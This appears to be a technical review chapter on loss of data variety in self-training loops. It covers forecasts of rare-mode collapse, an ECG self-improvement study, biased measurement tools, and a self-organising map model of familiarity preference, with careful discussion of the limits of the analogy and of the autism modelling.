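*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) presents a way to estimate the risk that a loop will lose a rare kind of example, without waiting for that kind to disappear. The estimate comes mostly from single rounds of training. In the paper's loop, each model trains on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model, and noise may alter some of the generated ones. A run counts as a failure if the most typical examples of a rare kind, its *core*, have less than half their original share after six rounds.

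The method separates chance in the data from the behaviour of the learner. Given the current model, we can calculate the exact chance of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set. Suppose 40 of the 128 examples are real and the model generates the other 88. If 5% of real examples are rare but the model's rate has fallen to 1%, the chance that the next training set contains no rare examples is 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.99⁸⁸, or about 5%. If the model's rate were still 5%, the chance would be 0.14%.

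To find out how the learner responds, the researchers train many models for one round each, on sets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how often each model generates the rare kind. They combine these results with the chance calculation to get a table of probabilities for moving from one count of rare examples to another. They then apply the table repeatedly to predict the risk after six rounds.

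The forecasts were fixed before the full loops that tested them were run. For nine of ten small generative models of points in a plane, the predicted risk of failure was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. In one setting, for example, the forecast was a 25.6% chance of failure, and 26.4% of the runs failed. The tenth model, a standard form of an image-generation method called DDIM, had an average error of 16.4 points. Its outputs kept drifting in later rounds, so its behaviour in one round did not reliably predict its behaviour in the next. A change to its sampling procedure reduced the error to 4.9 points.

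Zhang and colleagues also tested small Fashion-MNIST images of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20% of the real images. With added noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Some altered T-shirts now counted as bags, and good examples of bags had become less typical. A builder who tracked only the number of bags would have missed this loss. Across four settings, the forecast risks were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that assumed each model copies the proportions in its training set.

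The method still requires some multi-round runs, because its single-round training sets come from the outputs of short pilot loops. It also needs thousands of training runs, which is practical for tiny models but not for large ones, and the tests included no large language models. The method has to be recalibrated for each kind of noise. In one noisy setting, the failure rate predicted from noise-free runs was 9%, but 35% of runs failed.

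### When the loop's own score keeps improving

A model can keep improving on the questions that guide its training after it has almost stopped improving on others. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In each round, they used the model's mistakes on 3,000 feedback questions to design three sets of 10,000 training questions. They trained a version of the model on each set plus the earlier data, and kept the version that did best on separate selection questions. They also measured its average score on seven outside tests.

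| Round | Error on feedback questions | Outside score | Gain in outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 32.8% | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The feedback error fell by 5 to 7 points every round. A builder watching only that number would have expected the third round to be almost as useful as the first, but scores on four of the seven outside tests fell in the third round.

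As a control, Wang and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing 10,000 additional questions, each starting from the model after round 1. Ordinary training questions raised the outside score by 0.93 points, a fixed mixture that included artificially altered recordings raised it by 2.34, and a mixture chosen from the model's mistakes raised it by 3.01. Most of the advantage over ordinary questions therefore came from the new kind of data, and only 0.67 points came from using feedback to select it.

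These figures are better as an illustration than as firm evidence. The paper gives a standard deviation of 1.40 for the outside score after the first round, so the last gain of 0.38 could easily be chance. A separate table with three training seeds shows gains of 3.25, 1.86 and 2.56, which don't shrink steadily. In another table, the overall development score is identical to the outside score both before and after the first round, so the two may not have been separate. The researchers haven't released the code or training data that could settle this. They also didn't measure the variety of the data, so the results show that a feedback score can mislead but not that narrowing was the reason.

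Keeping the best of several versions can inflate a score too. If three versions are equally good and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 1.2 points better than it is. The team should test the chosen version again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### Telling harmful narrowing from useful specialisation

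Losing variety can be harmless or even useful. A program that reads contracts doesn't need recipes in its training data, and a model that stops giving wrong answers has less varied outputs. To judge the harm, a builder can check whether performance has fallen on the kinds of input the system will receive, whether a little more training would restore what it lost, and whether training on unselected data would have worked better.

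Evaluations should weight performance by expected use. Suppose narrowing raises accuracy on contracts from 80% to 90% and lowers it on recipes from 80% to 40%. If 90% of requests concern contracts, overall accuracy rises to 85%, but if half do, it falls to 65%. The change is worthwhile only if contracts make up more than 80% of requests. If a mistake about a recipe is five times as harmful as one about a contract, that threshold rises to about 95%. For a system that generates many answers and keeps one that passes a check, the relevant measure is pass@k, with k set to the number of answers the system will generate in use.

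To test how easily the narrowed model can relearn a lost skill, the builder trains a copy of it on a small set of recipes and counts how many examples it needs to return to its old accuracy. For comparison, the builder gives the same training to an untrained copy of the original design, or to an earlier model that never had the skill. If the narrowed model needs 200 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, most of the ability was probably still there. If the narrowed model needs more examples than the comparison model, training may have damaged its ability to learn, as in the experiments on primacy bias. The builder should also check that the model is still accurate on contracts after relearning recipes.

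This test assumes that the missing examples still exist. Saving the original data and model usually takes few resources compared with training. But an agent that collects its data by acting can't recover observations it never made, so the same loss of variety is harder to reverse.

The control learner helps the builder decide what to change. If it loses as much accuracy on recipes as the learner that selects its own data, the selection rule isn't the cause, and the builder should look for a problem in the supply or the training method. If the selected data produce a better model on the cases that matter, the narrowing may be acceptable. A model can also improve in every category and still do worse than its control, which means that selection made the improvement smaller.

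In the second round of the electrocardiogram study, training on selected data worked better than training on the same amount of ordinary questions. The paper reports no such comparison for the third round, when four outside scores fell, and no relearning test.

### Measuring tools that share the learner's biases

The program that sorts or compares examples can miss the same things as the learner. Suppose a rare kind of example falls from 5% of the data to 1%. A classifier recognises 90% of the examples of this kind but also mislabels 4% of all other examples as belonging to it. The measured share falls only from 8.3% to 4.9%, and it would still be 4% if the rare kind disappeared completely.

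If people check a sample of the labels, the team can estimate both error rates and correct the measured share. Here, the true share is (measured share − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04). The team has to repeat the check as the outputs change, because a classifier that was accurate on early outputs may be less accurate on later ones, as with the noisy T-shirts that counted as bags.

Embeddings can have similar gaps. When Su and colleagues used an embedding designed to represent style, their measures couldn't track variety in meaning. Results also differed among embeddings designed to represent meaning. For example, the average distance between pairs of texts was only weakly related to how evenly the texts were spread across topics with one embedding, but strongly related with another. Comparing two embeddings can reveal such problems, but agreement between them doesn't prove the measurement is right, since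 both may have learned from similar text.

A language model from the learner's own family is a particularly risky judge of variety or correctness, because the two may make the same mistakes. Human readers, programs that run code, and simple counts are less likely to share those mistakes. If people read 300 outputs drawn at random, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a given kind that makes up 1% of the total.

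The builder can also test a measure before relying on it by deliberately damaging a copy of the data, much as Su and colleagues did. Removing most examples of a rare kind should lower the measured share of that kind by about as much as its true share fell, and replacing half the dataset with paraphrases of the other half should lower a measure of semantic variety. If the readings barely change, the builder needs a different measure before starting the loop.

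## The self-organising map with a familiarity preference, and how far the analogy holds

In 2004, Lennart Gustafsson and Andrew Papliński published an experiment in which a small neural network received data from two sources and preferred the more familiar one. When the preference was strong, the network learned one source at the expense of the other. The experiment is simple enough to follow step by step, but it can be a misleading guide to larger systems because they differ from it.

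The network was a self-organising map, a design by Teuvo Kohonen. Such a map consists of artificial neurons, or *units*, at fixed places on a grid. Each unit has a list of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, one for each number that describes an input. Training moves the weights towards the inputs without using labels or rewards.

### How the map learns

Revithis and Marcus (2025), in *Cognitive Modelling Aspects of Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, describe the standard algorithm:

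1. Give every unit random weights.
2. Take an input x and find the unit whose weights are closest to it. This unit is the *winner*.
3. Measure each unit's distance d from the winner on the grid, and calculate h = exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ is the width of the winner's *neighbourhood*.
4. Replace each unit's weights w with w + ηh(x − w), where η is the step size.
5. Do the same for all the other inputs, then reduce σ and η and begin another pass.

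Suppose five units are arranged in a row, each with a single weight. The input is 70, the neighbourhood width is 1, and the step size is 0.5.

| Unit | Weight before | Distance from winner | h | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 0.14 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 0.61 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.61 | 35.2 |

Unit 4 wins because its weight is closest to 70. Unit 5 changes most, although its weight was far from the input, because it is next to the winner. After many such updates, neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. With a neighbourhood width of 0.5, unit 5's weight would have moved only to 23.4. Late in training, when the neighbourhood is this narrow, each input therefore changes little more than the winner.

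The width and the step size both shrink exponentially. In pass n, the step size is η₀ exp(−n/τ), where η₀ is its starting value and τ sets how fast it falls. If η₀ is 0.5 and τ is 100, the map can soon barely learn anything new. If a new kind of input first appears in pass 500, and the same unit wins it once in every pass from then on, all of that unit's remaining updates would move it only about 29% of the way to the input. If the input first appeared in pass 1,000, they would move it about 0.2% of the way.

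Revithis and Marcus report that a map still forms reasonably well with a constant, moderate step size, but that the neighbourhood has to shrink.

### Why the map softens an imbalance

More of the map's units come to represent frequent inputs than rare ones. *Brain Connectivity Impairments and Categorization Disabilities in Autism* (2018), which describes another map model, also treats this as a general property of maps in the brain. But the number of units isn't directly proportional to the number of inputs. In the 1980s, Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten showed that in a one-dimensional map, the density of units is proportional to the density of inputs raised to the power 2/3. This relationship between the two densities is called the map's *magnification*.

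The exponent comes from asking where the units stop moving. Let w(r) be the weight of the unit at position r in the row, and let P be the density of inputs. When an input falls near w(r + q), the unit at r + q wins, and the unit at r moves in proportion to h(q)[w(r + q) − w(r)]. At equilibrium, these movements average to zero:

∫ h(q) [w(r + q) − w(r)] P(w(r + q)) w′(r + q) dq = 0.

If the neighbourhood is narrow, each factor can be expanded around r. The terms in q cancel because the neighbourhood is symmetric, and the terms in q² leave

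(P w′)′ + ½ P w″ = 0, so P′/P = −(3/2) w″/w′,

where each dash means a derivative with respect to r. P is therefore proportional to (w′) to the power −3/2. Since the density of units is 1/w′, it is proportional to P to the power 2/3.

Units are therefore only about 4.3 times as dense where inputs are nine times as dense. If two equally wide regions supply 90% and 10% of the inputs, they get about 81% and 19% of the units. In the log-odds model, this would cut a lead by a third in each round, so a selection rule based on shares of units would need a multiplier above 1.5 to make the lead grow.

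The result holds only if the map is already ordered, the steps are small, and the neighbourhood covers several units but is narrow compared with the distance over which the input density changes. If only the winner moves, the exponent drops to 1/3, and inputs nine times as dense get about 2.1 times the density of units. The calculation doesn't directly apply to two separate clusters with a gap between them, so 4.3 isn't a prediction for the 2004 experiment. The softening also doesn't help a source that the map never trains on.

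### Four ways of shifting attention

Gustafsson and Papliński compared their two sources to dialects of a language. Each source had 30 stimuli, representing speech sounds, in three clusters, representing phonemes, according to *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Lanillos et al., 2019).

Marilungo (2020), in *Un contributo di sintesi dei modelli computazionali dell’attenzione*, describes the steps in a closely related 2003 version. A source chosen at random produced a stimulus, and an attention rule decided whether the map trained on it. The rules differed in how they treated a stimulus from the source the map wasn't attending to.

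| Attention rule | Response to the other source | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty seeking | Always shifts to it | Learns both sources |
| Impaired shifting | Rarely shifts (1% of the time in the 2003 version) | Learns both, often telling stimuli apart slightly better |
| Familiarity preference | Shifts less often to the less familiar source | Learns only one source well if the preference is strong |
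| Familiarity preference with impaired shifting | Rarely shifts, and prefers the familiar source | Learns both more often than with familiarity preference alone |

The map's familiarity with a source increased as the average distance between the map's units and that source's stimuli decreased. At the start, neither source was familiar, so the map shifted freely between them.

*Two lectures on autism* (Gustafsson, 2004) describes a version with more complex stimuli. The map became familiar with the less variable source, B, faster than with A. Once B had passed a threshold and was more familiar than A, the map stopped shifting. It then learned B well and neglected A.

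The model measures familiarity by the distance from a stimulus to the nearest unit, which gives less variable sources an advantage. Suppose the stimuli from source B spread evenly over a line of length 1, those from A spread over a line of length 2, and each source has ten evenly spaced units. The average distance to the nearest unit is 0.025 for B and 0.05 for A, so B counts as more familiar even though the map has been trained on both sources equally often. The rule therefore responds to low error as well as to past exposure, and it would favour a simple source over a complicated one from the start.

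With a weaker preference, some maps learned both sources and others learned only one. When one source was less variable, the maps that learned only one source always learned that one. Gustafsson and Papliński noted that a system containing many such maps would have very uneven abilities.

### Why rare shifting did less harm

If both sources produce stimuli equally often, the novelty-seeking map shifts about 500 times in 1,000 steps. A map that shifts on only 1% of those occasions does so about five times. The 1% chance applies in both directions, so over a long run the map still spends equal time on each source. Each stay lasts about 100 stimuli from one source, and small step sizes let the map average over many stays. But in a short run, five shifts could easily leave an uneven mix by chance.

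A familiarity preference makes the chances unequal. If the map always returns to B when it can but accepts only 1% of its opportunities to shift to A, about 2% of its training stimuli come from A.

Gustafsson and Papliński were surprised that adding impaired shifting to a familiarity preference made normal maps more likely. This may be because the impairment also delays the map's return to its preferred source, B. With familiarity preference alone, a visit to the other source, A, lasts for about two of A's stimuli, because the next stimulus from B ends it. If the map also shifts back to B at only 1% of its opportunities, a visit to A lasts for about 100 of A's stimuli, which may be long enough for A to become familiar too.

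A long first stay with B could instead increase B's lead. This would fit Lanillos and colleagues' finding that the combination still impaired the map in some cases. Testing the explanation would require recording how long each visit lasted and how familiar both sources were when it ended.

### A controller that offers the neglected source more often

Gustafsson and Papliński also tried to correct the narrowing without removing the preference, by adding a controller that they compared to early intervention in a child's learning. According to Gustafsson, the controller recorded when the map accepted or rejected a shift to each source, and it set the probability that the next stimulus would come from A. When the map began to reject a source, the controller offered that source more often.

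The controller overshot and had to switch its favoured source several times. Eventually the map became familiar with both sources and shifted between them again.

To see why changing the supply can work, suppose again that the map accepts 1% of its opportunities to shift to A and every opportunity to return to B.

| Share of offered stimuli from A | Share of training stimuli from A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
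| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 76% |

Offering A more often gives the map more chances to shift to A, and each visit lasts longer because B has fewer chances to end it. The table also suggests a reason for the overshoot. Raising A from 90% to 95% of the supply changes it from a minority of the training data to a large majority, so a controller that makes big adjustments, or waits a long time to see their effects, can easily go too far.

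The controller can't help if the map rejects every stimulus from A, because offering more of them changes nothing. The controller has to act while the map still accepts some, or the attention rule has to guarantee stimuli from A a minimum chance of being accepted.

Someone using this method in a data-selection system would also need to know which source each example came from and be able to change the supply. The controller could do both because Gustafsson and Papliński had defined the sources themselves. Without knowing the sources, no one can tell from rejection counts that a topic is missing. Systems that set their own questions have the same problem when they have no outside list of topics.

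### The autism model and its disputed premise

Gustafsson and Papliński proposed the experiment as a model of autism. They wanted to distinguish between two explanations for differences in attention, a general difficulty in shifting it and a preference for the familiar. Because only familiarity preference produced strongly narrowed maps, they concluded that it was the more likely cause of autism. That conclusion goes beyond the simulation, which shows what several programmed rules do to a map and isn't evidence about how autistic people learn or why they are autistic.

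Researchers also disagree about whether autistic people have difficulty shifting attention. The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior* reports a study in which autistic children had more trouble switching between sounds and pictures than typically developing children or children with intellectual disability. In an eye-tracking study described in PsyPost's *Sticky attention in autism*, autistic and non-autistic children took similar times to look from a central target to one at the edge of a screen. Among the autistic children, those who shifted more slowly tended to have stronger sensory responses.

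The studies used different tasks, so both results could be right. Difficulty with shifting also differs from a preference for the familiar, and difficulty with shifting alone didn't narrow the maps.

A later simulation is consistent with that part of the 2004 results. Tan, Cho and Nguwi (2016), in *Simulating cortical maps for attention shift in autism*, measured how readily a map adapted to new stimuli. Their "attention index" was about nine times as high for normal learning as for learning with impaired attention shifting, yet both produced similar maps. According to Marilungo, they represented the impairment by lowering the map's learning parameters, so the simulation didn't exactly repeat the earlier experiment.

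### Changing the map instead of its data

Revithis and Marcus altered the map itself. They built on Gustafsson's earlier theory that autistic people's brain maps have unusually narrow groups of neurons that respond together, and represented this with a narrower neighbourhood.

They trained six-by-six maps on four strategies for completing a 20-piece jigsaw puzzle, such as working row by row or starting with the edges. One group of maps had a starting neighbourhood width of 3, and another had a width of 1.15. Each setting had 25 maps with different random starting weights.

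The wide neighbourhood produced maps that represented all four strategies, with gradual transitions between them. In Revithis and Marcus's example for the narrow neighbourhood, neighbouring units represented either the row-by-row or the column-by-column strategy, with nothing in between. They argue that such a map would fail to recognise variations on either strategy. Their evidence is mainly typical examples, and they don't report how often each kind of map appeared.

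Both groups received the same data, so selection did not cause this loss. Someone who saw only the finished maps could mistake it for the effect of a familiarity preference. This is another reason to train a control learner on unselected data before attributing a loss to a selection rule.

Revithis and Marcus also tried restoring the map's ability to change. They point out that brain maps don't freeze. In one experiment, a monkey lost a finger, and over several weeks the part of its brain that had responded to that finger began to respond to the fingers beside it. In their modified map, the neighbourhood repeatedly returns to its starting width and shrinks again during training.

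This produced much the same maps as the standard schedule, at both the wide and narrow settings. *SOM Cognitive Modeling of Autistic and Schizophrenic Traits* (Revithis, Wilson and Marcus, 2013) had reported a similar result from more than 150 simulations. Neither study combined the modified map with a familiarity preference. If the attention rule kept rejecting source A, widening the neighbourhood wouldn't bring A back, because the map would still have no data from it.

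A resemblance between a map and a condition is weak evidence for any particular cause. Revithis and Marcus used a narrow neighbourhood to model both autism and delusions in schizophrenia, although they say this doesn't mean that the two are the same. In *A Computational Approach to Perception and Language in Autism*, Tovar made units cooperate more, which is roughly the opposite of narrowing the neighbourhood, and also found behaviour that resembled autism.

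Lanillos and colleagues describe another model, made by Gerardo Noriega in 2007, that is closer to a familiarity preference. In it, the map's units move more strongly towards stimuli from one domain. A moderate pull improved the map's coverage of that domain but too strong a pull reduced it, so extra attention to one kind of data doesn't guarantee that a learner will represent even that kind well.

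### Models of infant curiosity

Infants often prefer a familiar stimulus after seeing it briefly, but prefer a new one after seeing the first for longer. *Familiarity-to-novelty shift driven by learning* (Wang, Chandrashekhariah and Spina, 2011) proposed that infants prefer whatever they are currently learning about fastest. The paper also introduced the Selective Learning map, a modified self-organising map based on biology.

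An invented example shows how this could produce the switch. Suppose an infant's error on a picture falls from 10 to 9 after the first look, then to 6, 3, 2 and 1.9 with further looks. The error on a second picture, not yet seen, would fall in the same way. After one look at the first picture, another look would reduce its error by 3, while a first look at the second picture would reduce that picture's error by only 1, so the infant prefers the familiar picture. After four looks at the first picture, another would reduce its error by only 0.1, so the infant prefers the new one.

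A rule like this favours intermediate novelty, because learning is slow both on pictures the infant has mastered and on pictures too unfamiliar to make sense of yet. In the 2004 experiment, the rule would eventually have turned the map away from B, since progress on B would slow as the map learned it. The familiarity preference instead favoured B more as the map improved. Unlike the infant in the example, a real system would have to estimate its progress from some practice on every source.

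Simply preferring the less familiar source would also have prevented B from taking over, because training on A would make A more familiar. If A's stimuli cover twice the distance of B's, the two sources become equally familiar when A has about two thirds of the units. But preferring novelty can also narrow a map, because a source that covered ten times the distance of the other would take about 91% of the units, even if it contained only noise.

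Novelty can also affect how much a learner changes in response to an example without affecting which example comes next. *Infant categorization as a dynamic process linked to memory* (Althaus, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a map whose step size increased when a stimulus was far from the nearest unit. The map received each of eight drawings of invented animals once, and only the winning unit moved.

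They then compared the map's error on the average animal with its error on an unusual one. The last drawing in the sequence made the biggest difference. If it was close to the average, the map's error was clearly larger on the unusual animal, but if it was further away, the two errors were about equal. Experiments with ten-month-old infants, which used looking time as the counterpart of the map's error, matched this prediction.

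The researchers chose the order of the drawings, so neither the infants nor the map selected their own data. Still, the result suggests that staying highly adaptable has an advantage and a risk. If the 2004 map had stayed highly adaptable, the few stimuli it accepted from A would have changed it more, but later stimuli from B could have overwritten that learning just as quickly.

Althaus and colleagues note that Twomey and Westermann had already used an auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, to replicate an earlier finding about the order of these drawings. Order effects of this kind are therefore not unique to self-organising maps.

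### Where the map overstates narrowing

The most obvious limitation is that Gustafsson and Papliński built the preference into the attention rule. Their experiment shows what a strong familiarity preference can do, but it gives no reason to expect one in another system. Many modern selection rules select questions of intermediate difficulty, and language-model judges often show little preference for their own answers once researchers control for other explanations. Anyone who assumes that a system shares the map's preference will probably overestimate the risk that its training distribution will narrow. The exception is a judge that also trains on the data it selects, because its bias may grow, while the map's rule stays fixed.

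The map also overstates narrowing because its sources compete for a limited number of units. When a unit moves towards B, it usually becomes less useful for A. A large language model can often apply what it learns from one kind of text to another, and even modest transfer can cancel weak feedback. The analogy holds better for systems whose tasks have little in common or interfere with one another, as in ray interference, where progress on one skill temporarily makes another worse.

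The map's fading plasticity makes the damage look more permanent than it often is in a language model. By the time someone notices that a map has neglected A, its units may barely be able to move. A developer can usually fine-tune a language model on the missing material with a larger step size, if that material still exists. The primacy-bias experiments show that some networks lose the ability to learn from good data, but a developer should test for this instead of inferring it from a map whose plasticity is scheduled to fade.

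The same schedule limits how far the map can narrow, because the preference has no further effect on the units once they stop moving. A system that keeps training has no such limit, so a weak preference has much longer to act. The schedule probably makes the map understate recovery in a single short training run, and it may also make the map understate the eventual narrowing in a loop that continues over many rounds.

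### Where the map understates narrowing

The two sources kept producing the same stimuli whatever the map learned, so the controller could always bring source A back by offering it more often. In a replace loop, neglecting A would also reduce the supply of A, possibly until none was left to offer. The danger is therefore greater in a replace loop than in the map, which is a closer analogy for selection from a stored pool.

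The map also has no reward. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own answers pushes the model towards the outputs that score best, which can widen the gap between a common method and a rare one even when both are correct. The map's magnification instead narrows the gap between frequent and rare inputs, because it gives frequent inputs less than their proportional share of the units. The map therefore probably understates how quickly variety can fall in systems that train on rewards. But a reward that measures performance on both sources can protect variety, because neglecting A would lower the score. Gustafsson and Papliński's map had no such protection, so it may overstate the loss of variety in a system with a broad and reliable reward.

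The loss of one source is easy to notice in this experiment because there are only two. The neglected source accounted for three of the six clusters, and anyone looking at the finished map would see that its stimuli were poorly represented. In a collection with thousands of topics, a hundred topics that each make up 0.01% of the data could disappear and the total would shrink by only 1%. Narrowing can therefore go unnoticed more easily in an open-ended system than this experiment suggests.

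The two-source design also leaves out discovery. All 60 stimuli existed from the beginning, so a map that accepted everything would eventually see them all. An agent exploring a building, or a model writing its own mathematics problems, can miss things that never appear in its records. Even a map that learned both sources perfectly would overstate how well these systems might do, because it never has to find a third source.
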